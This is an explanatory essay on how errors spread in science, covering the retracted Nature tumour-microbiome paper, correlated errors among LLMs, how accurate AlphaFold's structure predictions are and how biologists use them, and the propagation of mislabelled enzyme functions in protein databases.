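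Finally, they applied the critics' method to all the available samples and still found differences between cancers. Gihawi and colleagues had called the association between microbes and cancer types a fiction without looking for such differences in their corrected counts, and this was a real gap in their analysis. It is still hard to tell from TCGA data whether the remaining differences come from tumours, hospitals or organs. But the original claim was much stronger than the claim that some differences exist.

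### How the errors spread

*Nature* retracted the paper on 26 June 2024, four months after the reply came out. Reviewers had examined the criticisms and the responses, and the editors wrote that the affected "conclusions are no longer supported". All the authors agreed to the retraction. By then the paper had 610 citations, according to the news site Retraction Watch, and had played a key part in founding the biotechnology company Micronoma.

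Most citations do no more than mention a paper. The more serious cases are those in which researchers downloaded the table and built new findings on it. Gihawi and colleagues list a dozen such studies:

- Hermida and colleagues (2022) used the normalized values to predict how long patients would survive and how they would respond to drugs.
- Mao and colleagues (2022) derived a 15-microbe signature of breast cancer survival from the same values. Their model included *Methanothermus*, which lives in hot vents on the sea floor.
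- Parida and colleagues (2023) used the raw counts and reported different microbes in the breast tumours of Asian, Black and white women.

The other nine also used the normalized values. Parida and colleagues avoided the second error by using raw counts, but not the first.

Methods spread as well as data. In 2022 Narunsky-Haziza and colleagues, whose team overlapped with the original one, reported that cancers also have characteristic fungi. Ge and colleagues found similar faults in that study. One lung sample supposedly contained 656,503 reads from the fungus *Trichosporon asahii*. Nearly all the matches fell on the same 80 letters of the fungal genome, and 58 of those were identical to a primer, a piece of artificial DNA that laboratories use in sequencing. In *Weighted gene coexpression network analysis and machine learning reveal oncogenome associated microbiome* (2023), Guan, Lin and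 colleagues then normalized the fungal study's data with Voom-SNM and cited the two earlier studies as evidence that the procedure works.

Corrections have spread more slowly. Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin (2025) report in *Retraction Note* that they re-analyzed their data after the *Nature* retraction, could not reproduce their results and withdrew their paper. The notice appeared in December 2025, about a year and a half after the retraction that prompted it.

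Ge and colleagues searched all 5,734 whole-genome samples in TCGA, covering 25 cancers, and found no evidence of a microbial community in any of them. With their stricter method, they still found more than 1,000 reads from human papillomavirus, a known cause of cervical cancer, in 50 of the 64 cervical tumours. The final version was published in *Science Translational Medicine* in September 2025, as ecancer reported. Some links between microbes and cancer look solid. *Interkingdom microbiome physiology in colorectal cancer*, a review by Pourbahrighesmat, Tojjari and colleagues (2026), treats bacterial signatures in stool as comparatively robust because researchers have found them repeatedly in separate groups of patients.

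### How many independent results there are

Sepich-Poore and colleagues began their reply by saying that several peer-reviewed papers had "independently verified or extended" their findings. A study that reuses the original data table cannot verify that table, but some of the support came from new samples. Nejman and colleagues, for example, reported bacteria specific to tumour types in a separate collection, although a later attempt to replicate this in breast cancer found no microbes.

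A standard formula from survey statistics shows how little such studies add. It gives the effective number of independent results, *n*ₑ, which is the number of independent studies whose average would be as precise as the average of *n* studies whose errors have a correlation of *r*. The earlier formula for the variance of an average with correlated errors can be rewritten as σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. Setting this equal to σ²/*n*ₑ gives

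*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

With 12 studies and a correlation of 0.8, the denominator is 1 + 11 × 0.8 = 9.8, so the 12 studies count as about 1.2 independent ones. Adding more studies barely helps, because *n*ₑ cannot exceed 1/*r*, which is 1.25 here.

| Correlation between errors | 12 studies count as | 100 studies count as | Upper limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12 | 100 | none |
| 0.2 | 3.8 | 4.8 | 5 |
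| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The 0.8 is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the correlation for the tumour studies. Each study was also about something different, such as survival, drugs or ancestry, so nobody would average their results. But they all relied on the premise that the microbes in the table had been in the tumours. Their errors about that premise were perfectly correlated, because if the table was wrong for one study, it was wrong for all of them. With *r* = 1, any number of studies counts as one. The normalized values would have produced signatures of cancer whether or not the tumours contained any microbes, so another signature was no evidence that they did.

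The same reasoning applies to the critics. The analyses of 2023, 2024 and 2025 come from overlapping teams using similar methods, and the last two are versions of the same work, so they count as little more than one result. They are still convincing because anyone can confirm that the reads labelled *Streptococcus* match the human genome.

The formula requires the correlation between errors, which is easy to confuse with the correlation between results. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) applies the formula to five LLMs that judged whether software packages were relevant to cryptography. The models' answers had a correlation of about 0.52, so the formula counts the five as about 1.6 independent models. But the same calculation would count five perfect models as one, because they would always give the same answer. Without ground truth, agreement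 between models doesn't show whether they are all correct or all making the same mistakes.

### Different models, similar mistakes

Studies can share errors without sharing a dataset if they rely on the same AI model. The evidence suggests that using models from different companies reduces this risk less than one might expect.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analyzed the answers of 71 LLMs to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong options at random. In a second set of 349 models, the average was 42%, compared with 13% expected at random. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often in their errors. So did more accurate models, even when they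 came from different companies and had different architectures.

These figures probably overstate how much the models have in common. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even people who had never met would tend to choose the same ones. The answer key may also contain mistakes, in which case the best models would agree on a correct answer that is marked wrong. But for a scientist who takes agreement as a sign of truth, it makes little difference whether two models are wrong together because of their training or because the question is misleading.

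In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine LLMs from seven companies to judge, for 1,000 items, whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The ground truth was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine counted as about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single model was right on 71.8%. Kohli estimates that a majority vote of independent models with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94%. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong on 9% of the items. The test was difficult because many items had divided the human judges, and the models date from 2024 and 2025. The nine also counted as about two independent judges on a second task, choosing the better of two answers.

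Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, examine why variety helps so little. Suppose two models wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have a correlation of *r*. The chance that both accept the same false claim is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If two models each accept 10% of false claims and the correlation between their errors (*r*) is 0.36, both models will accept 4.2% of false claims, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. Lowering *r* to 0.26 reduces this to 3.3%, while halving both error rates and leaving *r* at 0.36 reduces it to 2.0%. Choosing a less accurate second model because it has a different origin can therefore increase the share of false claims that both models accept, even if it lowers *r*.

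Gorbett and colleagues found the same pattern in 15 models from five families. They used simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. However, the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Choosing a second model from another company is still sensible if it is just as accurate, but agreement between the two models is not independent confirmation.

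### Scientific monocultures

In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, Messeri and Crockett (2024) argue that AI tools appeal to scientists because they promise to overcome human limits on productivity and objectivity. The same tools can lead scientists to believe they understand more about the world than they do. This illusion of understanding makes it hard for scientists to notice when a few methods, questions and viewpoints are crowding out the rest in their field. Messeri and Crockett expect such a monoculture to be less innovative and more vulnerable to errors.

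The word "monoculture" comes from farming. In an interview with Scientific American, Crockett explained that a field planted with a single crop is very productive, but one pest can destroy the whole harvest. In science, the equivalent of the pest would be an error that spreads through the whole system. The risk would remain even if developers stopped models from hallucinating, because part of the worry is that scientists will stop asking some questions.

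The tumour studies support part of this argument. A dozen groups relied on one table and none exposed its errors, although sea-floor microbes in breast tumours should have looked odd. But a convenient public file was enough to create this monoculture, without a chatbot or a dominant AI company. Public data also helped to end the problem, because Gihawi and colleagues needed the original reads, counts and code to find the errors.

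Critics of the monoculture argument mostly accept the danger but dispute how far AI is responsible. Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin think the loss of variety may or may not happen, and built a simulation to explore when a community that adopts AI tools becomes too uniform. *AI Tools Can Enhance, Not Threaten, Generalizability*, a reply to a later article by Crockett and Messeri about cognitive science, calls their critique "correct but incomplete". It distinguishes using LLMs to replace human participants from using them to make research on more varied groups of people practical. Shiffrin and colleagues hold that some illusions of understanding are integral to science. *Illusions of Understanding from Outsourcing Thinking to LLMs*, a 2026 commentary on their work, accepts this but argues that researchers who replace their own thinking with a model's outputs add avoidable illusions.

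A shared tool can still improve a field's overall accuracy if it is much better than the methods it replaces. Suppose 12 groups estimate the same quantity with their own methods, and each has an independent error of typical size 10. The average of their results has a typical error of about 2.9. If they all switch to an AI tool with a typical error of 3 and a correlation of 0.8 between the groups' errors, the typical error of the average falls slightly, to about 2.7.

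But readers can no longer tell from the scatter among the results how large the error is. With separate methods, the groups' results scatter by about 10, and anyone can work out from this that the average may be off by about 2.9. With the shared tool, the results scatter by only about 1.3, so a reader who believed the groups were independent would expect the average to be off by 0.4, about a seventh of the true figure of 2.7. Checking the average against one of the old methods would not expose the error either, because an error of 2.7 is too small to detect with a single result whose typical error is 10. To detect it, the field would need another method that is about as accurate as the tool and does not share its errors.

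## Predicted protein structures: how accurate they are and how they are used

Structural biologists can check their shared AI tool's predictions against laboratory measurements, which are more accurate and largely independent of the tool. They have done this for enough proteins to know roughly how often the predictions are wrong, by how much, and how far to trust the tool's confidence scores. But a single measurement can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more (Hill and Stein, *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, 2026).

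### What AlphaFold takes in and returns

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists call residues when they are in the chain. The residues share a common backbone, and each of the 20 standard amino acids has a different side chain. AlphaFold 2 takes a protein's sequence of residues, collects related sequences from other organisms and lines them up. Two positions that tend to change together from species to species are probably close together in the folded protein. A neural network uses many such hints to compute coordinates for the atoms. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also accepts DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs, and predicts how they fit together with the protein.

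AlphaFold also returns a pLDDT (predicted local distance difference test) score for each residue, which estimates how the residue would score on a test called lDDT. This test compares a prediction with a measured structure. It looks at the distances between a residue and its neighbours within 15 ångströms (Å), and calculates the share that the prediction gets right to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and two bonded carbon atoms are about 1.5 Å apart. The lDDT score is the average of the four shares, so a residue with shares of 50%, 70%, 90% and 100% scores 77.5.

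Nobody can compute lDDT without a measured structure, so AlphaFold estimates it. This estimate, called pLDDT, is itself an output of the model, not a check on it. It is a fairly good estimate. In DeepMind's own tests, it was too high about as often as too low, and its correlation with the true score was 0.76, so it explained about 58% of the variation in accuracy. Users conventionally treat scores above 70 as good enough to work with and scores above 90 as very reliable. Since lDDT only compares distances between nearby atoms, a high pLDDT does not mean that two distant parts of the protein are in the right position relative to each other. AlphaFold estimates the error in those relative positions separately, with a score called predicted aligned error.

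EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* now offers more than 260 million predicted structures. The Protein Data Bank (PDB), the public archive of measured structures, had about a thousandth as many entries in November 2026 (262,513, by PDBe's count). But parts of many predictions are unusable. In the bacterium *E. coli*, 73% of residues have a confidence score (pLDDT) above 90. In human proteins, only 36% do, and 42% score below 70, often because that part of the protein has no fixed shape.

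### Comparison with density maps

About four-fifths of the structures in the PDB come from X-ray crystallography. Researchers grow a crystal of the protein, pass X-rays through it and compute a density map, which shows where the electrons are. They then build a model of the atoms that fits the map and deposit it in the PDB. Researchers usually test AlphaFold by comparing its prediction with the deposited model. But maps are blurred in places, so a mismatch could come from an error in the deposited model, and some researchers suggested that AlphaFold's prediction might be more accurate.

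*AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2023) compared AlphaFold 2's predictions and the deposited models of 102 proteins with X-ray density maps made without using the deposited models. The average correlation with the maps was 0.86 for the deposited models and 0.56 for the predictions. The procedure for making the maps started from AlphaFold predictions, so any remaining bias should have favoured AlphaFold.

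Part of the gap came from predictions that were right in detail but bent or twisted overall. When the team smoothly deformed each prediction to follow the overall shape of the deposited model, the average correlation rose to 0.67, closing a little over a third of the gap to 0.86. The rest came mostly from local errors.

A prediction can also differ from a crystal structure because proteins are flexible and packing into a crystal distorts them. To measure this effect, the team compared 926 pairs of measured structures, each pair showing the same protein crystallized in two different arrangements. The table gives the error in the position of each residue's central carbon atom, with the crystal pairs as a baseline.

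| Residues | Median error | Share off by more than 2 Å |
| --- | --- | --- |
| pLDDT above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| pLDDT 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| pLDDT 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| pLDDT below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Pairs of crystals | 0.3 Å | 5% |

The scores are informative, since the error rises steadily as they fall. Most atoms in the top row are very close to the right place, but 10% are off by more than 2 Å. If errors followed a bell curve in each direction with the same median of 0.6 Å, fewer than one atom in 100,000 would be that far off. A user who takes a pLDDT of 95 to mean an error of about half an ångström will usually be right but occasionally be badly misled.

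Side chains matter because much of a protein's binding to other molecules depends on them. To judge them separately, the team attached the predicted side chains to the measured backbone. They left out residues with a pLDDT below 70 and residues that touched a neighbouring molecule in the crystal. Of the rest, 20% had a side chain that differed from the deposited model by at least 1.5 Å, and 7% clearly conflicted with the map. The true error rate is probably between the two. For the pairs of crystals, the corresponding figures were 6% and 2%. AlphaFold did no better on the residues biologists care about most. The papers that originally described these proteins named 733 residues, and 7% of those also conflicted with the map.

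These results make AlphaFold look more reliable than it is for human proteins generally, because 86% of residues in the sample had a pLDDT above 90, a far higher share than is typical. A larger part of the predicted structure of a randomly chosen human protein is likely to be unreliable, although low pLDDT scores will give some warning.

### Which uses tolerate the errors

Whether an error of 1 Å matters depends on the purpose. It makes little difference to biologists who trace evolution by comparing distantly related proteins, whose structures differ by 2 or 3 Å anyway. A small error also doesn't matter to someone who only needs to recognize a protein's overall shape. *AlphaFold two years on* (Kovalevskiy, Mateos-Garcia and Tunyasuvunakool, 2024), a review by Google DeepMind staff, describes a team that found an unknown component in its map of a bacterial transport system. The team searched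 the AlphaFold database for a protein of the same shape, found LucB, and confirmed in the laboratory that LucB comes out attached to the rest of the system.

Drug design requires much more accurate structures, because a misplaced side chain can block a pocket or open one that does not exist. Suppose a pocket has 11 residues, and each side chain has a 7% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.93¹¹, or 55%. With a 20% error rate, it is 91%. Errors probably cluster, which would lower both figures, and not every misplaced side chain spoils a search for drugs. Still, the pocket can be wrong even when nearly every residue in the structure is right. AlphaFold 2 also predicts the protein without the drug or any metal ions, and some pockets change shape when something binds.

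### Predictions as starting models

The best-documented use of predicted structures is to help determine structures experimentally. An X-ray detector records the strength of each diffracted wave but not its phase, the point in its cycle when it arrives. Crystallographers need both to compute a map of the protein's electron density. In molecular replacement, they take a model that resembles their protein, work out where it sits in the crystal and calculate approximate phases from it. A predicted structure can now serve as that model. Previously, this method required a measured structure of a similar protein, which was unavailable for many proteins.

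*Accelerating crystal structure determination with iterative AlphaFold prediction* (Terwilliger, Afonine and colleagues, 2023) tested AlphaFold 2's predictions on 215 structures, from which the 102 in the other study were later drawn. Experimenters had solved all 215 by a more laborious method, which they typically choose when they expect molecular replacement to fail. Kovalevskiy and colleagues report that molecular replacement succeeded in 208 cases, but this counts every case in which the software found a position for the prediction in the crystal, and some of those positions were wrong. After automatic rebuilding, 187 cases (87%) gave a map that matched the known structure.

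A researcher who did not know the correct structure would also have noticed most of the failures from the X-ray data. Crystallographers hold back a small part of their measurements as a test set and call the model's disagreement with it free R. The median free R was 0.30 in the successful cases. In most of the failures, free R was above 0.5 or the score for the model's placement in the crystal was below 100, compared with about 1,000 in a typical success.

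X-ray data can also correct a poor starting model. One prediction was off by 2.9 Å overall, but after one round of rebuilding against the data, the model was within 0.1 Å of the deposited structure. However, free R measures how well the whole structure fits the data, so it is better at revealing a wrong starting model than a single wrong side chain left over from it.

Predictions can also lead to other kinds of experiments. Kovalevskiy and colleagues describe biologists who were studying midnolin, a protein that helps cells destroy other proteins. AlphaFold predicted that midnolin binds to a particular strand in its targets. When the biologists altered or removed that strand in several targets, midnolin no longer bound to them. Predictions can help correct measured structures too. In at least one such structure, the experimenters appear to have assigned residues to the wrong places along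 the chain, and a model rebuilt with AlphaFold's help fitted their data well.

### Tests with altered binding sites

AlphaFold 3 and several similar systems predict the structure of a protein together with the molecule bound to it, a task called co-folding. This is closer to what drug designers need. When given the location of the binding pocket, AlphaFold 3 places more than 93% of small molecules within 2 Å of their true position, against about 60% for AutoDock Vina, a standard physics-based program. But a model could get such scores either by learning the forces between atoms or by memorizing where similar molecules sit in similar proteins, and it is hard to tell which from a benchmark of ordinary proteins.

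Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested this question by altering the binding site of CDK2, an enzyme that binds ATP, which supplies cells with energy. Given the normal sequence, AlphaFold 3 placed ATP within 0.2 Å of its measured position. The team then replaced every residue in the binding site with glycine, which has almost no side chain. This removed the positive charges that had held the negatively charged ATP, but AlphaFold 3 and three other models still put ATP in the same place.

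Next the team replaced all 11 residues with phenylalanine, whose bulky ring should have filled the pocket. Some of the models shifted the ATP, but two left it entirely inside the pocket, and several predictions had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible. CDK2 with ATP was in the models' training data, so the team repeated the test on a complex that was not in the data, the enzyme MEK1 bound to a drug-like molecule. Three of the four models again left the molecule nearly where it had been.

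The glycine result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a co-folding model has to put the molecule somewhere, even if the real molecule would float away, and the old pocket may be as good a guess as any. Nobody measured what the altered proteins do. The overlapping atoms are harder to explain away. Still, the models seem to have learned some chemistry, though familiar patterns often override it. When the team gradually modified a sugar so that it could no longer bind well, AlphaFold 3 moved it out of its pocket step by step, and another model, Chai-1, moved it out at the first change.

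The team ran AlphaFold 3 on 285 complexes to check whether its confidence score could help users spot this problem. Among those with a score above 80, it put the molecule within 2 Å of its original position 78% of the time with the pocket intact and 42% to 52% of the time with the pocket destroyed. Filtering by confidence barely changed the pattern. This is a serious limitation for chemists, because a high score does not show that the pocket would hold the compound. John Moult, a co-founder of CASP, the blind contest in which AlphaFold became known, called structure prediction "largely solved" in 2020. But he told Randolph, in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* (2026), that predicting how proteins change shape and how molecules bind to them is not.

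### Tests with altered sequences

Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026), in *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, altered 200 whole protein sequences, replacing 5% to 70% of the residues with ones chosen to do as much damage as possible, and ran AlphaFold 3 on the results. They compared structures by TM-score, which runs from 0 to 1, with 0.5 or higher indicating the same overall fold. With 40% of the residues replaced, AlphaFold 3 on average still predicted the same fold for single-chain proteins as it had for the original sequences. Most single-chain proteins also kept their predicted fold when the team deleted 10% of the residues.

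Natural proteins can differ in more than half of their residues and still share a fold, so stability with 40% changed is not implausible. But evolution has eliminated changes that would ruin natural proteins, whereas Feldman and colleagues deliberately chose such changes. Although they did not make the altered proteins in a laboratory, it is reasonable to infer that many would not fold.

Their test on 15 fold-switching proteins depends less on that inference, because earlier experiments had shown that certain changes make these proteins adopt a different shape. The team altered the residues or regions involved, and AlphaFold 3 mostly still predicted the original shape.

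The confidence scores did fall, but late. AlphaFold 3 gives each structure a ranking score, and users commonly treat 0.6 or more as high confidence. The average score was 0.73 with 5% of residues replaced and 0.62 with 20% replaced. It dropped into the low range only at 40%, when the real protein would probably have already lost its structure.

A follow-up study, *AlphaInterp* (Feldman and Skolnick, 2026), examined the inner workings of AlphaFold 3 to find the reason. Feldman and Skolnick ran the model on 400 proteins that appeared after its training data ended, with and without the related sequences it normally looks up. Without them, the average TM-score against the measured structure fell from 0.94 to 0.54. This suggests that AlphaFold 3 works largely by recognizing a protein's family. If so, a damaged sequence still gets the family's shape because it still resembles its relatives. Feldman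 and Skolnick also copied the model's internal state from an excellent prediction into its processing of unrelated proteins that it had predicted badly. The model's estimates of the distances between residues became much more certain, although the proteins had not changed.

However, "memorization" is too simple a description of what AlphaFold does. In the tests with altered sequences, AlphaFold 3 was just as insensitive to the changes for proteins with no close relative in its training data as for those with one. Roney and Ovchinnikov, whose work Kovalevskiy and colleagues discuss, gave AlphaFold 2 a sequence and a set of decoy structures, but no related sequences. Its confidence scores closely matched how near each decoy was to the true structure, with a correlation of 0.925. They concluded that AlphaFold has learned something like an energy function, a measure of how well a sequence suits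 a shape, but needs related sequences to find the right shape.

For a natural protein with many relatives, it does not matter much which account is right, because relatives tend to share a shape. It matters a great deal to someone who wants to know whether a mutation found in a patient breaks a protein, or whether a newly designed sequence will fold. If a mutation leaves the prediction unchanged and the score is good, that is only weak evidence that the protein itself is unchanged.

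### Disordered proteins

About a third of human proteins are intrinsically disordered, meaning that they have no stable shape or have long stretches without one. AlphaFold has to return coordinates for these stretches too, so users rely on the pLDDT score to recognize that those coordinates are meaningless. In *Hallucinations in AlphaFold 3 for Intrinsically Disordered Proteins*, Gopalan and Narayanan (2025) tested the score on 72 proteins from DisProt, a database of experimentally confirmed disorder. They counted a residue as ordered if its pLDDT was above 70 and disordered if it was below.

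AlphaFold 3's predictions did not match the database for 32% of residues. For 10% of residues, it predicted order in a region known to take on a shape under some conditions, such as when it binds to another molecule. Gopalan and Narayanan class the other 22% as hallucinations, and they report hallucinations in 18% of the residues known to take part in biological processes. Each protein had 15 predictions from three runs, and the results hardly differed. A biologist who reran AlphaFold 3 to check a structure would therefore have found agreement even where the prediction was wrong, because every run uses the same model.

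The 22% probably overestimates how much structure AlphaFold 3 invented, because it also counts ordered residues that were given too low a confidence score. For 45 of the 72 proteins, DisProt had no record of whether they ever take on a shape, so some of the supposed hallucinations may be shapes that the proteins take on when they bind. The sample is also small, and the cutoff of 70 is a rule of thumb.

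Williams, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Categorizing prediction modes within low-pLDDT regions of AlphaFold2 structures*, show how crude that cutoff can be. They examined the low-scoring parts of AlphaFold 2's human predictions. Much of this material is wide, empty loops with impossible bond angles, which they call barbed wire and which anyone who looks closely can recognize as meaningless. But some low-scoring regions are compact and well formed, and several of these closely matched measured structures. Only 35 of the 551 predictions with a long region of this kind had a measured structure that covered much of the low-scoring part, so nobody knows how many of the others are right, and a low pLDDT is still a good reason for suspicion. Williams and colleagues also note that regions which fold only on binding can get high scores, so a high pLDDT does not guarantee that the shape exists when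 the protein is alone.

### Whether biologists act on predictions without experiments

Biologists have not begun to measure fewer structures, as they might have if they treated predictions as finished results. The wwPDB, which runs the archive, received more than 20,000 new structures in 2025 (wwPDB 2026). Hill and Stein found almost no change in the rate of measurement after AlphaFold's release, and no shift towards proteins that AlphaFold predicts badly. But crystallographers began to use predictions as starting models, especially for proteins with no measured relative.

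*AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) reports that 20.5% of the structures deposited in 2024 came with papers that cited AlphaFold 2. These structures fit their data slightly worse than others. The difference disappeared among crystals that gave equally sharp data, so it probably arose because researchers use AlphaFold on harder proteins. A study by Innovation Growth Lab (2025), which Google DeepMind supported, also linked AlphaFold to more unusual structures and found that resolution was lower in these less explored areas.

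Far more biologists use protein structures than measure them, but the evidence about these users is indirect. *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation*, a 2026 NBER digest of Hill and Stein's work, reports that after AlphaFold's release, papers on proteins without a measured structure increased by 16% to 25% relative to papers on proteins that had one. Sun and colleagues used an LLM to identify papers that rely on structural information. Among these, papers that cited AlphaFold 2 studied proteins with no measured structure at about three times the rate of papers that did not cite it. Google DeepMind (2025) counts more than 200,000 papers that used elements of AlphaFold 2 in their methods, many more than experimenters could have checked by measuring new structures.

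A growing body of research concerns proteins whose shape is known only from a prediction. Experiments can still test the conclusions without measuring that shape. The midnolin team never measured the complex that AlphaFold had predicted, but its experiment tested the claim that mattered. None of these studies counted how many papers draw a conclusion from a predicted structure without any such test. The evidence that this is common still consists mostly of descriptions of practice like Zakharova's. Measuring how common it is would require reading a random sample of the papers.

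Drug discovery is the field with the most to lose from a wrongly predicted binding pocket, and there is little sign yet that it has rushed to use predicted structures. Hill and Stein looked at published experiments that test whether small molecules bind to a given protein. For proteins whose first structure came from a prediction, they found no increase in such experiments in the three years after AlphaFold's release, although the results were noisy. The data come from the scientific literature, so they would not show companies' unpublished experiments.

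## Predictions that become the data for further predictions

Biologists who download a structure from the AlphaFold database can tell that it is a prediction. Guesses are harder to spot in databases of protein function, which mix them with experimental findings. Once someone copies a guess into a new entry, it can look just like a finding, and other researchers and programs may build on it.

### Copying labels between similar proteins

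An annotation is a label that describes what a protein does. For an enzyme, a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction, the label names the reaction. Determining a protein's function by experiment takes a lot of work, so biologists usually run a program that finds a similar labelled sequence and copies its label. The copied label is often a good guess, because similar proteins tend to share an ancestor and do the same job. *Biological databases in the age of generative artificial intelligence* (Pop, Attwood and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2017 count of the enzyme labels in UniProt, the most widely used protein database. Only about 7,000 of the 214,000 labelled proteins had a label that came from an experiment.

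Programs also copy labels that were themselves copied, so one mistake can start what Gilks, Audit and colleagues (2005) call a chain of misannotation. In 2002 they published a probabilistic model of such chains in a single simple database. Their 2005 paper, *Percolation of annotation errors through hierarchically structured protein sequence databases*, extended the model to databases with several levels.

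Errors accumulate when labels are copied in a chain. Suppose the first label is correct, each copy has a 5% chance of introducing an error, and no later copy accidentally corrects one. After *n* copies, the share of correct labels is 0.95ⁿ, so 40% are wrong after ten copies and more than half are wrong after 14.

Now suppose that after each round of copying, curators check a random share *q* of the new labels and correct every error they find. If a share *w* was wrong before the round, the share wrong after it is (1 − *q*)(*w* + (1 − *w*)*e*). This stops changing when it equals *w*, which happens at

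*w* = (1 − *q*)*e* / (*q* + *e* − *qe*).

The share of wrong labels settles at about 31% with *q* = 10% and at about 5% with *q* = 50%. Checking even a tenth of new labels would be an enormous job. According to *Microenvironment awareness pragmatic analysis for generative enzyme function reasoning*, UniProt has more than 253 million sequences, and curators have reviewed fewer than 0.3% of them by hand.

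The calculation assumes that errors are independent, that curators never make mistakes, and that every copy comes from the latest round. The last assumption overstates the errors in most databases. If each new entry copies a randomly chosen older one, chains of copies stay short. In a database that grows from *N*₀ experimental labels to *N* labels without checking, the share of correct labels is about (*N*/*N*₀)⁻ᵉ. Growth from 7,000 to 214,000 labels would put an average of 3.4 copies between a label and an experiment, and about 16% of the labels would be wrong. But the calculation with checking overstates the benefit of corrections, because it counts only the newest labels. When a curator corrects an old entry, existing copies of it stay wrong.

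### How many labels are wrong

Schnoes, Brown and colleagues (2009), in *Annotation Error in Public Databases*, measured how often databases mislabeled sequences in 37 enzyme families that experimenters had studied unusually well. They checked whether each of the 7,255 sequences that four databases assigned to these families had the sequence patterns and specific residues that the reaction requires. In Swiss-Prot, the part of UniProt that curators review by hand, the error rate was close to zero for most families. The other three databases, which relied mostly on automatic annotation, had average error rates of 5% to 63% across the six larger groups to which the families belong. In ten of the families, more than 80% of the labels were wrong in at least one database.

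The check was also a computation, but it had correctly classified 26 of the 27 proteins that experimenters characterized later. The error rates don't apply to proteins in general, because Schnoes and colleagues chose families with close relatives that catalyse different reactions, which makes copying a label from one protein to another especially risky. About 85% of the errors were labels more specific than the evidence supported. A typical case is a protein that clearly belongs to a broad group of enzymes but has the name of the wrong member.

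Errors also became more common over time. Almost none of the sequences that researchers submitted to one of the databases in 1993 had a wrong label, compared with about 40% in 2005. Schnoes and colleagues suspect that copying spread the errors. For example, one protein had the label "mandelate racemase", although its sequence matches a different enzyme, and 11 very similar proteins had the same wrong label. But a program could also have made the same mistake on all 12 proteins without copying, and the database does not record where its labels came from.

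*Annotation inconsistencies beyond sequence similarity-based function prediction* (Promponas, Iliopoulos and Ouzounis, 2015) reconstructs histories that are better evidence of copying. The researchers found 99 protein entries described as "Putaitve", a misspelling of "putative" that few people would produce independently. Many of these entries came from a single genome project, so part of the spread may have happened within one team. A more serious case began in May 2010 with a fungal protein that supposedly contained aconitase, an enzyme involved in energy production. The researchers found no sign of the aconitase part in other data. Between November 2012 and April 2014, four related proteins from other fungi entered the databases as aconitases. They do not resemble aconitase at all, so a program could hardly have labelled them that way except by copying.

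Jones, Brown and Baumann (2007), in *Estimating the annotation error rate of curated GO database sequence annotations*, estimated an error rate of 49% for labels that curators had inferred from sequence similarity and 13% to 18% for the rest. They added errors to the database at known rates, measured how much less often the labels of similar proteins matched, and worked backwards from the match rate in the original data. Both estimates are rough, because the method relies on a guess about how often the labels would match if they were all correct, and it counts missing labels as errors.

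Few errors get corrected. Schnoes and colleagues later rechecked 111 of the wrong labels and found that 107 had not changed. Goudey, Geard and colleagues (2022) partly explain why in *Propagation, detection and correction of errors using the sequence database network*. GenBank, the main American archive of genetic sequences, lets only the original submitters correct an entry. Even when they do, records often do not state where a label came from, so nobody knows which other entries need the same correction.

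Wrong labels also get into journals. Percudani, Carnevali and Puggioni (2013), in *Ureidoglycolate hydrolase, amidohydrolase, lyase*, traced confusion over a group of enzymes that break down a nitrogen compound. Databases listed some of them as releasing ammonia when they release urea, and one published three-dimensional structure was labelled with the wrong reaction.

### Labels from machine learning

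A single wrong label can mislead a machine-learning model trained on thousands of labels if the model has few similar proteins to learn from. *Probabilistic annotation of protein sequences based on functional classifications* describes a statistical classifier that moved a correctly labelled enzyme into the wrong class with a probability of 1. The cause was one similar protein, whose database label contradicted the publication behind it. When the researchers corrected that label, the classifier put the first enzyme in the right class. The probability of 1 did not reveal the error because it measured how well the enzyme fitted the labels in the database, including the wrong one.

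Newer models also make a different kind of mistake. DeepECTransformer, a neural network, predicted the exact reactions of 453 *E. coli* proteins that supposedly had no known function. *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions* (de Crécy-Lagard, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compared each prediction with databases and published experiments.

| Result | Predictions |
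| --- | --- |
| Correct, but already in UniProt | 136 |
| Correct, but less precise than the label in UniProt | 27 |
| Correct and missing from UniProt | 3 |
| Neither confirmed nor refuted | 42 |
| In conflict with the evidence | 245 |

Most of the successes are little evidence of the model's ability to predict. In 121 of the 136 cases in the first row, UniProt had exactly the same enzyme number, and 87% of these were already in the version of UniProt that supplied the training data, which is the simplest kind of data leakage.

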